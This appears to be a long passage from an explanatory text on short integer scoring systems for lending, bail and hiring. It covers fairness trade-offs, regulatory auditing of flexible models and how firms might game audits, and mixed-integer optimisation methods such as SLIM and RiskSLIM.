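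The result was starker for the Broward County criminal records. Among scoring systems with five nonzero weights and the same margin, even the one with the smallest gap predicted reoffending an average of 18.7 percentage points more often for Black defendants than for everyone else. A court that required a score this short and this accurate could not have avoided a large disparity.

The credit card data show that sparsity also rules out some of the worst scores. These are the ranges at a 10 percent margin, where a negative number means that the score predicts default more often for women than for men:

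| Nonzero weights allowed | Worst for women | Best for women |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −21.5 points | +12.0 points |
| 9 | −12.4 points | −0.9 points |

Langlade and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that discrimination against women is inevitable with nine weights. The figure of −0.9 is an average over five samples with a standard deviation of 10.8 points, so a nine-weight score could probably have favoured women in some of them. The nine-weight score has a much better worst case, so it might be safer for a lender that never checks for disparity. A lender that searches for the fairest accurate score has more to gain from 15 weights.

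These scores could use sex as a feature. One published example predicts default for anyone with more than 10 points. It gives 5 points for a late payment in each of two particular months and 2 points for being a woman. A man who was late in both months has 10 points and isn't predicted to default, but a woman with the same record has 12 and is. It might be harder to find a score that offsets a disparity without using sex, so the published ranges could be wider than those available to a lender who isn't allowed to use it.

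### Unequal gains from flexible mortgage models

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, studied the opposite change, from a traditional model to a flexible one. They used American mortgage data to compare default predictions from logistic regression and machine learning. In a VoxEU column about an earlier draft, which covered about 10 million loans made between 2009 and 2013, they compare a random forest with a logistic regression, neither of which used race. They report that the random forest rated about 65 percent of white and Asian borrowers as less risky than the regression had, compared with about 50 percent of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

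The forest might have been using other features as proxies for borrowers' race. To test this, Fuster and colleagues added race to the regression. This produced less than 10 percent of the total improvement in prediction, and nearly all the rest came from replacing the regression with the forest. So the unequal gains came mainly from the forest's greater flexibility in combining permitted features such as income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value.

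The hiring example produces the same pattern, even though the more detailed model has no bias or error. When the employer considers experience as well as the qualification, everyone with experience gets a higher score and everyone without it gets a lower one. That raises the scores of 60 people in A but only 30 in D. More accurate predictions lower the scores of people whom the old rule overrated by grouping them with stronger applicants, and a disadvantaged group may have more such people.

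A group can receive worse scores on average and still get more loans. Fuster and colleagues estimated that machine learning would help disadvantaged groups get mortgages, but that its unequal effects would show up in the interest rates borrowers pay. A bank that replaced its regression with machine learning could therefore lend to more Black and Hispanic borrowers while widening the gap in interest rates, and a regulator who checked only approvals would miss the wider gap.

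### What decides which group loses

If group D satisfies the disadvantage condition, its share is lowest among the best applicants, so ranking people by their exact value selects the smallest share from D of any rule that ignores group membership. Greater accuracy then reduces D's share unless the institution corrects for it. A short score can look fairer simply because it distinguishes less accurately between applicants, but the strongest members of D can lose places to weaker applicants as a result.

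The effect is different if the missing information is relatively favourable to D. Suppose 50 of the 80 D applicants without the qualification had experience, rather than 20. D would then make up 71 percent of the experienced applicants for the last 20 places, compared with 67 percent of all applicants for those places. Adding experience to the rule would raise D's share of all 100 places from 33.3 to 34.3 percent. The effect depends on who is strong among the people near the cutoff, and the groups' overall averages can be a poor guide to that.

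New data can help disadvantaged groups more than a more flexible formula can. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found that a widely used American credit score predicts default less precisely for traditionally under-served groups. The main cause is that credit reports contain less useful information about them, so better modelling of the same reports can't fix the problem. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* tested models that added cash-flow data to credit reports. The machine-learning model with both kinds of data predicted best in every subgroup and, at most risk thresholds, approved the most people in most subgroups. A linear rule can use cash-flow data too, if the lender is willing to add a few features to the score.

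An institution can test a proposed simplification by scoring the same applicants with the short rule and the fuller one, then counting, by group, the people whose decisions change. This count doesn't require outcome data, so it can include everyone the institution turned away. Finding out whether the people rejected only by the short rule would have done well is much harder, because the institution never accepted most of them.

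## Restricting the model or auditing a flexible one

A short score can lose accuracy and hurt the people whose best evidence it leaves out. A flexible model can avoid both problems, but it lets a lender pursue its own interests in ways that outsiders can't see. A regulator could restrict lenders to rules simple enough to read in full, or allow flexible models and control a summary of how they behave. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) worked out when each policy serves the regulator better and tested both on American credit card records.

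### What the regulator gives up under each policy

Suppose a lender wants only to predict repayment accurately, while the regulator also wants a smaller gap between two groups' average scores. Under the first policy, the lender must use a linear formula with a few features. Because the regulator can read all the weights in that formula, it can also dictate them.

Under the second policy, the lender may use any model. The regulator picks a few features and fits a linear regression that predicts the model's *scores* from them. The weights in this regression are the summary, and the regulator decides what they must be. A lender that cares only about accuracy will change its model just enough to produce the required weights, so the regulator gets what it wants on everything the summary covers but has no influence over the rest of the model.

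The first policy costs the regulator whatever part of its ideal model a simple formula can't express. The second costs it whatever part of its disagreement with the lender the summary can't express. Auditing is better when the disagreement is easier to describe than the regulator's ideal model. In symbols, the condition is

min over β of E[(L(x) − R(x) − β·s)²] < min over γ of E[(R(x) − γ·t)²].

L(x) and R(x) are the scores that the lender's and the regulator's ideal models give an applicant with features x. The summary uses the features s, and the simple formula uses the features t. E is the average over applicants, and β and γ are the weights that minimize each side.

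The left-hand side depends on how large the disagreement is as well as how well the summary captures it. It is small when the two parties want nearly the same scores, even if no summary could describe how they differ, and it can be large when they disagree greatly, even if the summary captures most of the disagreement.

Sometimes the two sides agree about each applicant's risk and differ only over which applicants matter most. A flexible model that is right about everyone then suits them both, and the regulator doesn't need a summary. A simple formula has to be wrong about some people, and the two sides would choose different people. (This assumes plenty of data. With few records, a flexible model has to make compromises too.)

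### Which features belong in the summary

In one of Blattner and colleagues' examples, a company lets a manager build a screening model from two facts, whether an applicant has a degree and whether their CV has gaps. The manager wants to predict performance. The company also wants to avoid scoring women lower than men on average, and women's CVs have more gaps.

Suppose half the applicants have a degree, 30 percent have a gap, and the two are unrelated. The manager's ideal model adds 20 points for a degree and deducts 20 for a gap. The company agrees about the degree but would deduct less for a gap. We can measure the company's loss as the average squared difference between the scores applicants get and the scores it would give them. If the deduction is wrong by d points and the average score is right, the loss is d² × 0.3 × 0.7.

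| Policy | Loss if the company would deduct 12 | Loss if the company would deduct 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score based on the degree only | 30.2 | 5.3 |
| Any model, with a summary of how it uses the degree | 13.4 | 47.3 |
| Any model, with a summary of how it uses gaps | 0 | 0 |

The degree-only score deducts nothing for a gap, so it is wrong by 12 points in the first column. With the summary based on the degree, the manager can still deduct 20 points, which is wrong by 8.

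The degree accounts for more of the variation in the manager's scores, because it divides the applicants more evenly. A company that wanted to capture as much of the model's overall behaviour as possible would choose the degree. Blattner and colleagues call this the *agnostic* approach. A *targeted* summary covers whatever the two sides disagree about, in this case the gaps. In the second column, the agnostic summary does far worse than the simple score, because it controls the one weight nobody disputes.

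When the regulator is worried about a gap between groups, the best features for a targeted summary are those that best predict a person's group, even if they predict the outcome poorly.

### The credit card test

Blattner and colleagues used the credit files of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's boosted trees used 518 variables to predict default within two years, and each summary used five. The lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85 percent. The regulator penalised lower average scores for racial and ethnic minorities, although no model used minority status as an input.

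The table shows results for people outside the training data. The approval gap is the non-minority approval rate minus the minority rate. The last column gives the share of the variation in repayment that each model explains, calculated from the published prediction errors.

| Model | Approval gap | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no audit | 4.5 points | 28% |
| Boosted trees, agnostic summary | 0.9 points | 21% |
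| Boosted trees, targeted summary | under 0.1 points | 21% |
| Five-variable regression, lender's choice | 1.8 points | 15% |
| Five-variable regression, regulator's choice | 1.0 point | 12% |

The targeted audit nearly eliminated the gap, and the audited model still predicted much better than either simple model. The simple models' main drawback was their lower accuracy. They did better on fairness than the paper's introduction suggests, because it reports a reduction in the gap of only 1.0 percentage point, whereas the results show the gap falling *to* 1.0 point, a reduction of about 3.5 points.

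The agnostic summary mostly covered past trouble with debt. For example, the regulator cut the weight from 0.256 to 0.143 on the share of a person's accounts that had ever been delinquent. As a result, a share 10 percentage points higher added 1.1 points less to the predicted risk of default. The targeted summary included credit limits and whether people usually paid off their balance, which were more closely related to minority status.

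A second regulator cared only about accuracy in a downturn. For this regulator, the targeted summary was barely better than the agnostic one, because similar features predicted defaults in ordinary times and in a downturn. Blattner and colleagues describe audited flexible models as better for both sides, but in this test the lender gains from the targeted audit only if the regulator would otherwise dictate the simple model's weights. With the paper's weights on good and bad times, the lender's average error is 0.131 under the targeted audit, 0.142 with the regulator's five-variable model and 0.123 with its own.

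These figures come from the July 2023 version of the paper. Blattner and colleagues report the same main conclusions in the abstract of the May 2024 version.

### A weak simple benchmark

The lender's five-variable model did worse mainly because it used so few variables. A linear regression on all 518 variables had an AUC of 0.860, compared with 0.867 for boosted trees, and explained 26 percent of the variation in repayment. The five-variable model explained 13 percentage points less of the variation than the boosted trees did, with about 2 points due to linearity and about 11 due to using fewer variables. Most of the bail comparisons showed the same pattern.

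Five variables could probably have done better, too. Blattner and colleagues chose the five with the lasso, a fast method that shrinks weak weights to zero, because checking every set of five would have taken too long. The agnostic summary includes two nearly identical variables, having no debt collections and having no non-medical debt collections. A scoring system built by exact optimisation might have avoided this duplication and divided the raw counts into useful bands.

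The flexible models kept their advantage when the simple models and the summaries had ten or twenty variables. But the comparison didn't include the best scoring system of each size. The comparison is good evidence against making lenders use a five-variable regression, and much weaker evidence against linear rules in general.

### How a model can pass an audit and still do harm

Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations also applies here, because a summary has to be wrong about the model somewhere, and the lender may be able to choose where. Suppose the company in the hiring example requires CV gaps to have no effect on average. The manager could add 15 points for a gap if the applicant has a degree and deduct 15 if they don't. Half the applicants have degrees, so the summary shows a weight of zero, but everyone with a gap and no degree loses 15 points.

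A manager who cared only about accuracy would do this only if it improved the predictions. Blattner and colleagues assume that kind of manager or lender, so their results don't cover a firm trying to deceive its regulator.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) demonstrated attacks on two popular explanation methods in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), both methods can make a discriminating model look fair. A firm may also be able to deceive people without rigging its model. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) points out that there is usually no single correct explanation, so the firm can pick one that is hard to contest.

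Instead of relying on a summary, an auditor could submit test applications and compare the decisions. But the firm might change its model after the audit. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, 500 from each group, the model selects half of each group, and the auditor checks 100 decisions. However carefully the auditor chose those 100, the firm could switch to a model that gives the same 100 answers but has an 80-point gap in selection rates between the groups, according to a formula in *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026).

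That is the worst case, in which the firm can use any model. Yan and Zhang looked for test cases that would rule out such a switch in *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), and tried their method on linear models. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) that for models flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing the test cases beats picking them at random. A few well-chosen test cases can reveal most of what a short linear rule does, which is an argument for linear rules even if nobody reads them.

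Flexible models also have a simple defence, which is for the auditor to keep a copy of the approved model and later rerun it on a sample of real applications. This requires the firm to hand over its records and the model itself, which it may resist on grounds of trade secrecy.

### What an audit requires

In the credit card test, the regulator fitted its own ideal model to the lender's data before setting the required weights. A real regulator would need the same data, staff who could fit such a model, and a way to know who belongs to which group. Blattner and colleagues guessed minority status from names and addresses. They used the same guesses to design the audit and to measure the approval gap, so there could be a gap between the actual groups even though the measured gap was near zero.

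Audits would cost less if regulators carried them out only after something went wrong. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) gives the example of a regulator that wants a bank to lend cautiously when the bank's data show that a downturn is coming, and freely otherwise. Left alone, the bank always lends freely, which is worth 2 to the regulator on an arbitrary scale. Making the bank always lend cautiously is also worth 2. Checking every model before use is worth 2.75 minus the cost of a check. If the regulator checks only when a downturn has followed free lending, it checks a quarter of the time, and the value rises to 2.75 minus a quarter of the cost.

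This works only if the bank expects a penalty large enough to deter it. It also means the regulator steps in after borrowers have defaulted. Punishing every bad outcome without examining the model would be cheaper still, but it could make banks too cautious, because they would also be punished for bad luck. Gillis and colleagues see a case for simple models when audits are expensive, when the regulator and the firm want very different things, or when simple models lose little accuracy.

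The regulator also has to know what to look for. A summary designed to reveal racial disparities might not show that a model treats older applicants badly. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) suggest starting with error rates, which a firm can publish without helping applicants game the model or competitors copy it. If errors fell much more heavily on one group, or mostly in one direction, the firm would have to disclose more unless it could justify the pattern. This would let regulators find problems they hadn't predicted, but only in groups that someone had thought to measure.

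### Bail, lending and hiring

In bail, restricting the model to readable rules usually makes more sense. A county court makes few decisions and is unlikely to have anyone who can audit a flexible model, and a defence lawyer has to check a client's score before the hearing. Waiting for bad outcomes would also miss wrongful detentions, because a detained person has no chance to show up. A state that uses one model in every court can spread the cost of an audit, but the Kentucky results suggest that an additive model, whose curves the state could inspect, would be almost as accurate as boosted trees. Disclosure can support either policy. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes Idaho's law on pretrial risk assessment, which sets broad transparency requirements for both the model and its data.

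The case for auditing is strongest for large lenders. They make enough decisions that small gains in accuracy cover the cost of the audit, they soon learn which borrowers default, and their regulators often have a specific worry, such as an approval gap or losses in a downturn. Banks also have some of the necessary procedures. US guidance, as O'Shaughnessy described it in 2023, asked banks to document their design choices and have independent teams challenge their models. A regulator could require a targeted summary of the model and also check the actual approval gap, so that a lender couldn't pass on the summary alone. Applicants would still need individual reasons for a refusal, which a summary of the whole model can't provide. A credit union with a few thousand borrowers would probably do better with a published score.

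Hiring is harder, because there may be no regulator that inspects models before use. An employer with few past hires loses little by using a point score. A vendor that screens applicants for hundreds of employers is a better candidate for an audit, particularly if its model reads CVs, because simple rules handle them badly. The audit would have to examine each position separately, because pooled results could hide failures in particular positions, as the pooled selection rates did for pymetrics.

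## Learning a linear rule with mixed-integer optimisation

Blattner and colleagues used the lasso because checking every set of five credit variables to find the best one was too slow. Mixed-integer optimisation, which solves constrained problems where some unknowns must be whole numbers, can often find the best short rule without checking every candidate. It can also prove that no other permitted rule does better on the same data.

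### What ordinary fitting leaves out

An institution that builds a scoring system wants few mistakes, few features and small whole-number weights. Standard statistical software replaces these aims with others that are easier to optimise.

Logistic regression minimises a smooth loss, which is useful for estimating probabilities but differs from the number of wrong decisions. If a rule decides a case correctly with m points to spare, the case adds log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) to the total loss, and m is negative when the decision is wrong. Moving a case from 5 points wrong to 4 points wrong lowers the loss by 0.99, while moving one from 0.1 points right to 0.1 points wrong raises it by only 0.10. The regression would therefore turn nine narrowly correct decisions into narrowly wrong ones to bring a single case from 5 points wrong to 4, even though that case would still be decided wrongly.

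The lasso penalises the total size of the weights rather than the number of features, so the penalty that removes weak features also shrinks the remaining weights. *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning* (Justin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this effect can be, using crime data on 1,993 cities. Ordinary regression on 100 features explained 84 percent of the variation (an R² of 0.84). A lasso with four features had an R² of only 0.25, while a four-feature model fitted with a penalty for each feature used reached 0.81. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the lasso, because an analyst can refit the four chosen features without the penalty, which would recover some of the lost R².

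Neither method produces whole-number weights, so analysts usually round them afterwards, as Jung and colleagues did. Rounding can remove many weak features at once. Suppose ten features each have a weight of 0.14 and the largest weight is 0.9. If the weights are scaled so that the largest becomes 3 points, all ten round to zero, although their combined weight of 1.4 exceeds the largest.

*Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (Shiina, Ikeda and Takano, 2026) tests the effect of rounding by solving the same problem twice, once with whole-number weights required from the start and once with rounding at the end. The task was to predict high earnings from four questions, using census records. When weights could only be −1, 0 or 1, the AUC was 0.846 with whole numbers required from the start and 0.792 with rounding. When weights could go up to 2, both versions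 had an AUC of 0.849. So rounding does the most harm when the weights must be very small, which fits Jung and colleagues' finding that it did little harm with weights up to 3.

### Writing the problem down

Suppose a lender has records of six past borrowers and wants a rule based on years in the current job (x₁) and missed payments (x₂). The rule approves anyone whose total w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. The weights w₁ and w₂ must be whole numbers from −3 to 3, and the constant b must be a whole number from −10 to 10. Since every total is a whole number, approval requires a total of at least 1.

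Each borrower gets a yes-or-no variable e, which is 1 if the rule may misclassify that borrower and 0 if it must classify them correctly. The last column of the table gives the constraint that links e to the borrower's score.

| Borrower | Years in job | Missed payments | Outcome | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | Repaid | 6w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ 1 − 32e₁ |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | Repaid | 4w₁ + b ≥ 1 − 23e₂ |
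| 3 | 1 | 0 | Repaid | w₁ + b ≥ 1 − 14e₃ |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | Defaulted | 5w₁ + 2w₂ + b ≤ 31e₄ |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | Defaulted | 2w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 19e₅ |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | Defaulted | 3w₁ + b ≤ 19e₆ |

These are big-M constraints, and the Ms are the large constants 32, 23 and so on. If e₄ is 0, the fourth constraint requires a total of zero or less, so the rule must refuse borrower 4. If e₄ is 1, the total only has to be 31 or less. No permitted rule can give this borrower more than 5 × 3 + 2 × 3 + 10 = 31 points, so the constraint then has no effect.

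Two more yes-or-no variables, u₁ and u₂, record which features the rule uses. The constraint −3u₁ ≤ w₁ ≤ 3u₁ forces w₁ to be zero when u₁ is 0 and allows the full range when u₁ is 1. The constraint for w₂ has the same form. The lender then minimises

e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + e₅ + e₆ + 0.4(u₁ + u₂).

Each mistake adds a penalty of 1, and each feature used adds 0.4. Using both features adds 0.8, which is less than the penalty for one mistake, so the lender will never accept an extra mistake to drop a feature. A lender that cared more about keeping the rule short could raise the penalty per feature.

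The best rule has weights of 1 and −3 with b = 0. It gives the six borrowers totals of 3, 4, 1, −1, −1 and 3, so its only mistake is to approve borrower 6. Its objective value is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8.

The lender can add other requirements as constraints. The constraint w₁ ≥ 0 stops the rule from penalising a longer time in the job, and u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 limits it to one feature. In larger problems, the lender could require that two missed payments never count for less than one, or cap the number of good borrowers refused. The lender can add fairness requirements in the same way. With ordinary regression, an analyst usually has to adjust the weights by hand afterwards, which may make the rule less accurate.

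### Branch and bound

The example has only 7 × 7 × 21 = 1,029 possible rules, so a computer could try them all. With 20 features there would be more than a billion billion. Branch and bound avoids most of this work by proving that whole groups of rules can't contain the best one.

It starts with a relaxation, an easier version of the problem in which yes-or-no variables can be fractions and weights can be any number in their range. Every rule in the original problem is also allowed in the relaxation, so the relaxation's lowest objective value (the quantity being minimised) can't be higher than the original's. In the example, the best relaxed solution sets both weights to zero and b to 1, which approves everyone. The three defaulters each have a total of 1, so they count as only 1/31, 1/19 and 1/19 of a mistake. The relaxed objective value is 0.14.

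The lender now knows that the lowest possible cost is between 0.14 and 1.8. The optimality gap is the difference between these two bounds as a share of the lowest cost found so far, here (1.8 − 0.14)/1.8, or 92 percent.

To close the gap, the solver splits the problem by fixing a yes-or-no variable at 0 in one branch and 1 in the other. Suppose it splits on e₆, then e₂, then e₃, each time continuing in the branch where the variable is 0. Any branch where one of these variables is 1 has an objective value of at least 1. In the remaining branch, the rule must be right about borrowers 2, 3 and 6. None of them has missed a payment, and borrower 6's three years lie between the others' one and four. A linear rule that approves borrowers 2 and 3 must also approve borrower 6, which would be a mistake, so no rule satisfies this branch. Every rule therefore makes at least one mistake, and the gap falls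 to 44 percent.

The solver can then split on u₁ and u₂. A rule that uses both features has an objective value of at least 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. Further splitting shows that every rule with one feature makes at least two mistakes, for a value of at least 2.4, and a rule with no features makes three. No branch can have a value below 1.8, so the gap is zero and the solver has proved that the rule is optimal.

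An M that is too large slows this process. If the lender had used 1,000 in every constraint, each defaulter would have needed only a thousandth of a mistake, and the first bound would have been 0.003 instead of 0.14. The bounds in later branches would also be weaker, so the solver would have to split many more times before it could discard those branches. Very large constants can also cause wrong answers, because solvers accept values that are very close to a whole number. With an M of a million, a defaulter with 3 points needs an e of only 0.000003, and a solver may treat that as zero and not count the mistake. An M that is too small rules out some weights that the lender meant to allow. The safest choice is the smallest constant that works for each borrower, as in the table.

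The lasso is related to the exact problem through the constraints on u₁ and u₂. In the relaxation, u₁ only has to be as large as |w₁|/3, so a penalty of 0.4 per feature becomes a lasso penalty of 0.13 per point of weight. Justin and colleagues note that relaxing the big-M version of sparse regression gives the lasso in the same way, so the lasso is the first step of the exact search, without the splitting that follows.

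### SLIM and RiskSLIM

The toy problem is a small version of SLIM, the Supersparse Linear Integer Model. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems* (Ustun, Tracà and Rudin, 2013) introduced SLIM and applied it to datasets with thousands of records and tens to hundreds of features. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (Ustun and Rudin, 2015) added a way to discard part of the training data before the search starts. For that paper, Ustun and Rudin worked with Massachusetts General Hospital to build a screening score for sleep apnoea. SLIM also requires the weights to have no common factor, so it returns 1 and −3 rather than the equivalent 2 and −6. Zeng and colleagues' eight-feature scores for former prisoners were SLIM models.

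SLIM counts mistakes at a single cutoff, so its scores can rank people poorly away from that cutoff. It also gives no probabilities. If every mistake counts equally and few borrowers default, a rule that approves almost everyone makes few mistakes. When Chi and Birbil ran SLIM on the Give Me Some Credit data, its AUC was 0.51, barely better than guessing. Giving more weight to a missed default than to a wrongly refused borrower can prevent this, and Zeng and colleagues varied these weights across their 19 versions.

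*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2019) presents RiskSLIM, which minimises the logistic loss plus a penalty for each feature used, and requires small whole-number weights. Each total score corresponds to an estimated probability, so a court or lender can choose its cutoff later. Ustun and Rudin warn that rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression can distort the estimated probabilities in ways that are hard to repair.

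The logistic loss is a curve, which makes the optimisation harder, so RiskSLIM approximates it from below with straight lines called cutting planes. For a case with m = 0, the loss is 0.69 and falls by 0.5 per unit of m. The line that touches the curve there gives a loss of −0.31 at m = 2, where the true loss is 0.13. Adding a second line that touches the curve at m = 2 corrects this error, and the solver keeps adding lines wherever the approximation is too low. It needs to go through the records only when it adds a line, so the work of processing them grows in proportion to their number.

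Earlier cutting-plane methods solved a new mixed-integer problem after adding each cut, and each problem took longer to solve than the last. RiskSLIM instead adds the cuts during a single branch-and-bound search. Justin and colleagues point out that several general-purpose solvers can now handle this problem without specially written software.

### Choosing a different objective

Recent methods keep the short whole-number score but change what the solver maximises.

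Shiina and colleagues try to maximise AUC, which depends on pairs of people. For each pair of a good case and a bad one, their program assigns a penalty of 0 if the good case scores at least one point higher, 1 if the two tie, and 4 if the good case is three points behind. This "buffered AUC" is still a substitute, since it penalises a badly misranked pair more than a narrowly misranked one, while true AUC counts them equally. However, it doesn't need a yes-or-no variable for each pair. The program also limits the number of questions rather than the number of weights, so a question about age can have several answers with different points.

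The number of pairs grows quickly. A lender with 5,000 defaults among 100,000 loans would have 475 million of them. Shiina and colleagues therefore trained their scores on random samples of 300 records, which took between about 10 and 110 seconds on a computer with an Apple M1 chip. Averaged over six combinations of length and weight limits, their scores had the highest test AUC on three of four datasets:

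| Data | Buffered AUC | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths after lung surgery | 0.619 | 0.616 |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 0.987 | 0.982 |
| High earnings in census records | 0.856 | 0.840 |
| Bank customers accepting an offer | 0.634 | 0.686 |

In the first three rows, the margins are small and the best other method was the paper's own program with rounding at the end. On the bank data, a sample of 300 contained only about 34 customers who accepted the offer. A simple method that added one feature at a time could use all 36,000 training records and did much better, so more data helped more than a better objective did.

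Chi and Birbil maximise net benefit, which weighs the two kinds of mistake according to the cutoff. At a cutoff of p, the net benefit is

(defaulters flagged)/N − (good borrowers flagged)/N × p/(1 − p),

where N is the number of borrowers. A lender that refuses anyone with at least a 10 percent risk of default is in effect saying that catching one defaulter is worth refusing up to nine good borrowers, since p/(1 − p) is 1/9. Their program adds up the net benefit at several cutoffs, such as 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90 percent. With a single cutoff of 50 percent, it would simply count mistakes, as SLIM does.

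On the credit data, Chi and Birbil's four-feature score had a total net benefit of 0.0115. Logistic regression with eight features and a lasso with three both reached 0.0116, so optimising net benefit directly didn't increase it. The score beat RiskSLIM, which reached 0.0099. The score's estimated probabilities were also closer to the actual default rates than those of logistic regression, with an average error of 0.15 percentage points compared with 0.37. Some of that advantage may come from adjusting the probabilities after training, which Chi and Birbil did only for their own methods in the main comparison.

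Many institutions sort people into more than two groups, such as release, release with supervision, and detention. *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment* (Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues, 2025) presents a mixed-integer program that chooses the points and the cutoffs between groups together. Each person has a yes-or-no variable for every group, and big-M constraints make the assigned group match the score. The penalty for an error grows with the distance between the assigned group and the correct one, and it can be larger for underestimating risk than for overestimating it. The program also keeps a minimum distance between cutoffs, because a middle group with no training examples might otherwise disappear.

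Ganjkhanloo and colleagues tested the approach on a hospital score for the risk of falling. On new patients, the optimised points raised the share of high-risk patients placed in the right group from 30 to 48 percent, and the share of low-risk patients from 71 to 84 percent. The test changed only the points because the hospital wanted to keep its existing cutoffs. Most of the gain came from a smooth relaxation with rounded weights, which they used to give the solver a good starting point and which already placed 45 percent of high-risk and 80 percent of low-risk patients correctly.

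The test probably overstates how well both versions perform. The low-risk examples were patients who hadn't fallen and whom staff had judged not to need intensive precautions. The score could therefore do well partly by reproducing the staff's judgement, a problem that also arises when lenders know outcomes only for the people they approved.

### Problem sizes and running times

Chi and Birbil gave SLIM, RiskSLIM and their own net-benefit program ten minutes per training run on eight public datasets. The table shows the average solving time where the solver reported a proven optimum, and the average optimality gap at the time limit where it did not.

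| Data | Records | Features | SLIM | RiskSLIM | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 250 | 6 | under 0.1 s | 16 s | 0.2 s |
| Heart disease | 303 | 32 | 63% gap | 69% gap | 31% gap |
| Survival after breast surgery | 306 | 3 | 88 s | 12 s | 23% gap |
| Breast tumours | 683 | 9 | 9 s | 58% gap | 8% gap |
| Mammograms | 961 | 14 | 0.6 s | 6% gap | 1% gap |
| Spam | 4,601 | 57 | 90% gap | 100% gap | 4 s |
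| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 113 | 0.9 s | 47% gap | 83 s |
| Census earnings | 32,561 | 36 | 58% gap | 100% gap | 85% gap |

Dataset size alone explains little of how long SLIM takes. It solved the larger mushroom problem in under a second but took 88 seconds on 306 patients with three features. A linear rule can classify the mushrooms perfectly, and once the solver finds a rule with no mistakes, it has almost nothing left to prove. Survival after surgery is noisy, so even the best rule makes many mistakes, and the solver has to rule out every alternative that might make fewer. Lending and bail data are noisy too, so proofs are likely to be slow there as well.

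These times may overstate how long RiskSLIM usually takes, because Chi and Birbil allowed weights from −10 to 10 instead of its usual −5 to 5, which greatly increases the number of possible rules. Ustun and Rudin report that RiskSLIM consistently produced, within minutes, scores as good as those of the best competing methods.

Solvers have improved fastest on a related problem, ordinary regression limited to a few features. According to Justin and colleagues, the first big-M versions could handle dozens of candidate features or the low hundreds. A tighter formulation raised this to the low thousands, and specialised branch-and-bound software has since solved problems with hundreds of thousands. Exact methods for sparse logistic regression have reached only hundreds of candidate features, and RiskSLIM only dozens. That is enough for a typical court record or application form, but a bank with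 500 variables would need an analyst to narrow the list first.

A rule with a large optimality gap can still be good. RiskSLIM's score for the census data had a gap of 100 percent, but its test AUC was 0.881, compared with 0.891 for logistic regression. The solver may have found an excellent rule early but been unable to prove that it was close to optimal.

### What a certificate proves

When the gap reaches zero, the solver has a certificate of optimality, which is a proof that no permitted rule achieves a lower value of the chosen objective on the training data, given the features and limits on the weights. Ustun and Rudin argue that this helps institutions find out why a score performs badly. A court with a poor short score can't otherwise tell whether its software missed a better one. A certificate rules that out, so the court knows that it must relax a requirement, for example by allowing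 more features or larger weights.

A provably optimal score can still be useless. On the surgery data, the score RiskSLIM certified as optimal used no features and had an AUC of 0.50, while ordinary logistic regression reached 0.68. The whole-number weights were probably too coarse for features such as age in years. Each point in RiskSLIM multiplies the odds by about 2.7. With one point per year, a ten-year age difference would multiply them by about 22,000, which is worse than giving age no weight. Dividing age into bands would probably have solved the problem.

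The solver's report can also be wrong. On the spam data, it reported a proven optimum for the net-benefit program in four seconds. But SLIM's score, with the same range of weights, had a higher net benefit on the same training emails (0.315 compared with 0.298), and the penalty for SLIM's six extra features explains only about 0.004 of the difference. If the optimum were real, no rule that the program allowed should do better on the program's objective. Some of the email features are counts that run into the thousands, which require very large big-M constants, so the solver may have treated some mistakes as correct decisions. Or the program may have allowed a narrower range of cutoffs than SLIM did. An analyst should always recount a rule's mistakes directly from the data.

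Even a sound certificate says nothing directly about new applicants. The fact that there are only finitely many short scores does limit how far the training results can mislead. If there are K permitted rules and N training records, then with 95 percent probability no rule's true error rate exceeds its training error rate by more than

√((ln K + 3)/(2N)).

With nine features, weights from −3 to 3 and 21 possible cutoffs, K is about 850 million. The limit is 11 percentage points with 1,000 records and 1.1 points with 100,000. Real differences are usually smaller, because the formula gives the limit for the worst case. The formula applies only if new applicants resemble the people in the training data, and they often don't when the records include outcomes only for people the institution selected.

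With 1,000 records, proving that one score makes two fewer training mistakes than another has little practical value. Such a proof is more useful when the requirements are strict, because rounding and feature-by-feature selection are then more likely to miss a much better rule.

### Fast searches without a certificate

Liu and colleagues introduced FasterRisk in 2022. It produces the same kind of score as RiskSLIM but doesn't prove that the score is the best possible. FasterRisk adds features one at a time, keeping several promising sets of features at each step instead of only the best. It then swaps individual features to produce alternatives that fit about equally well, so that experts can choose among them.

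FasterRisk gets whole-number weights by trying several multipliers before rounding. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would round to 1 and 0, which drops the second feature. Multiplying by 5 first gives exactly 3 and 2, and dividing the total by 5 then gives the same probability as the original weights. This also avoids the problem with RiskSLIM's coarse weights on the surgery data.

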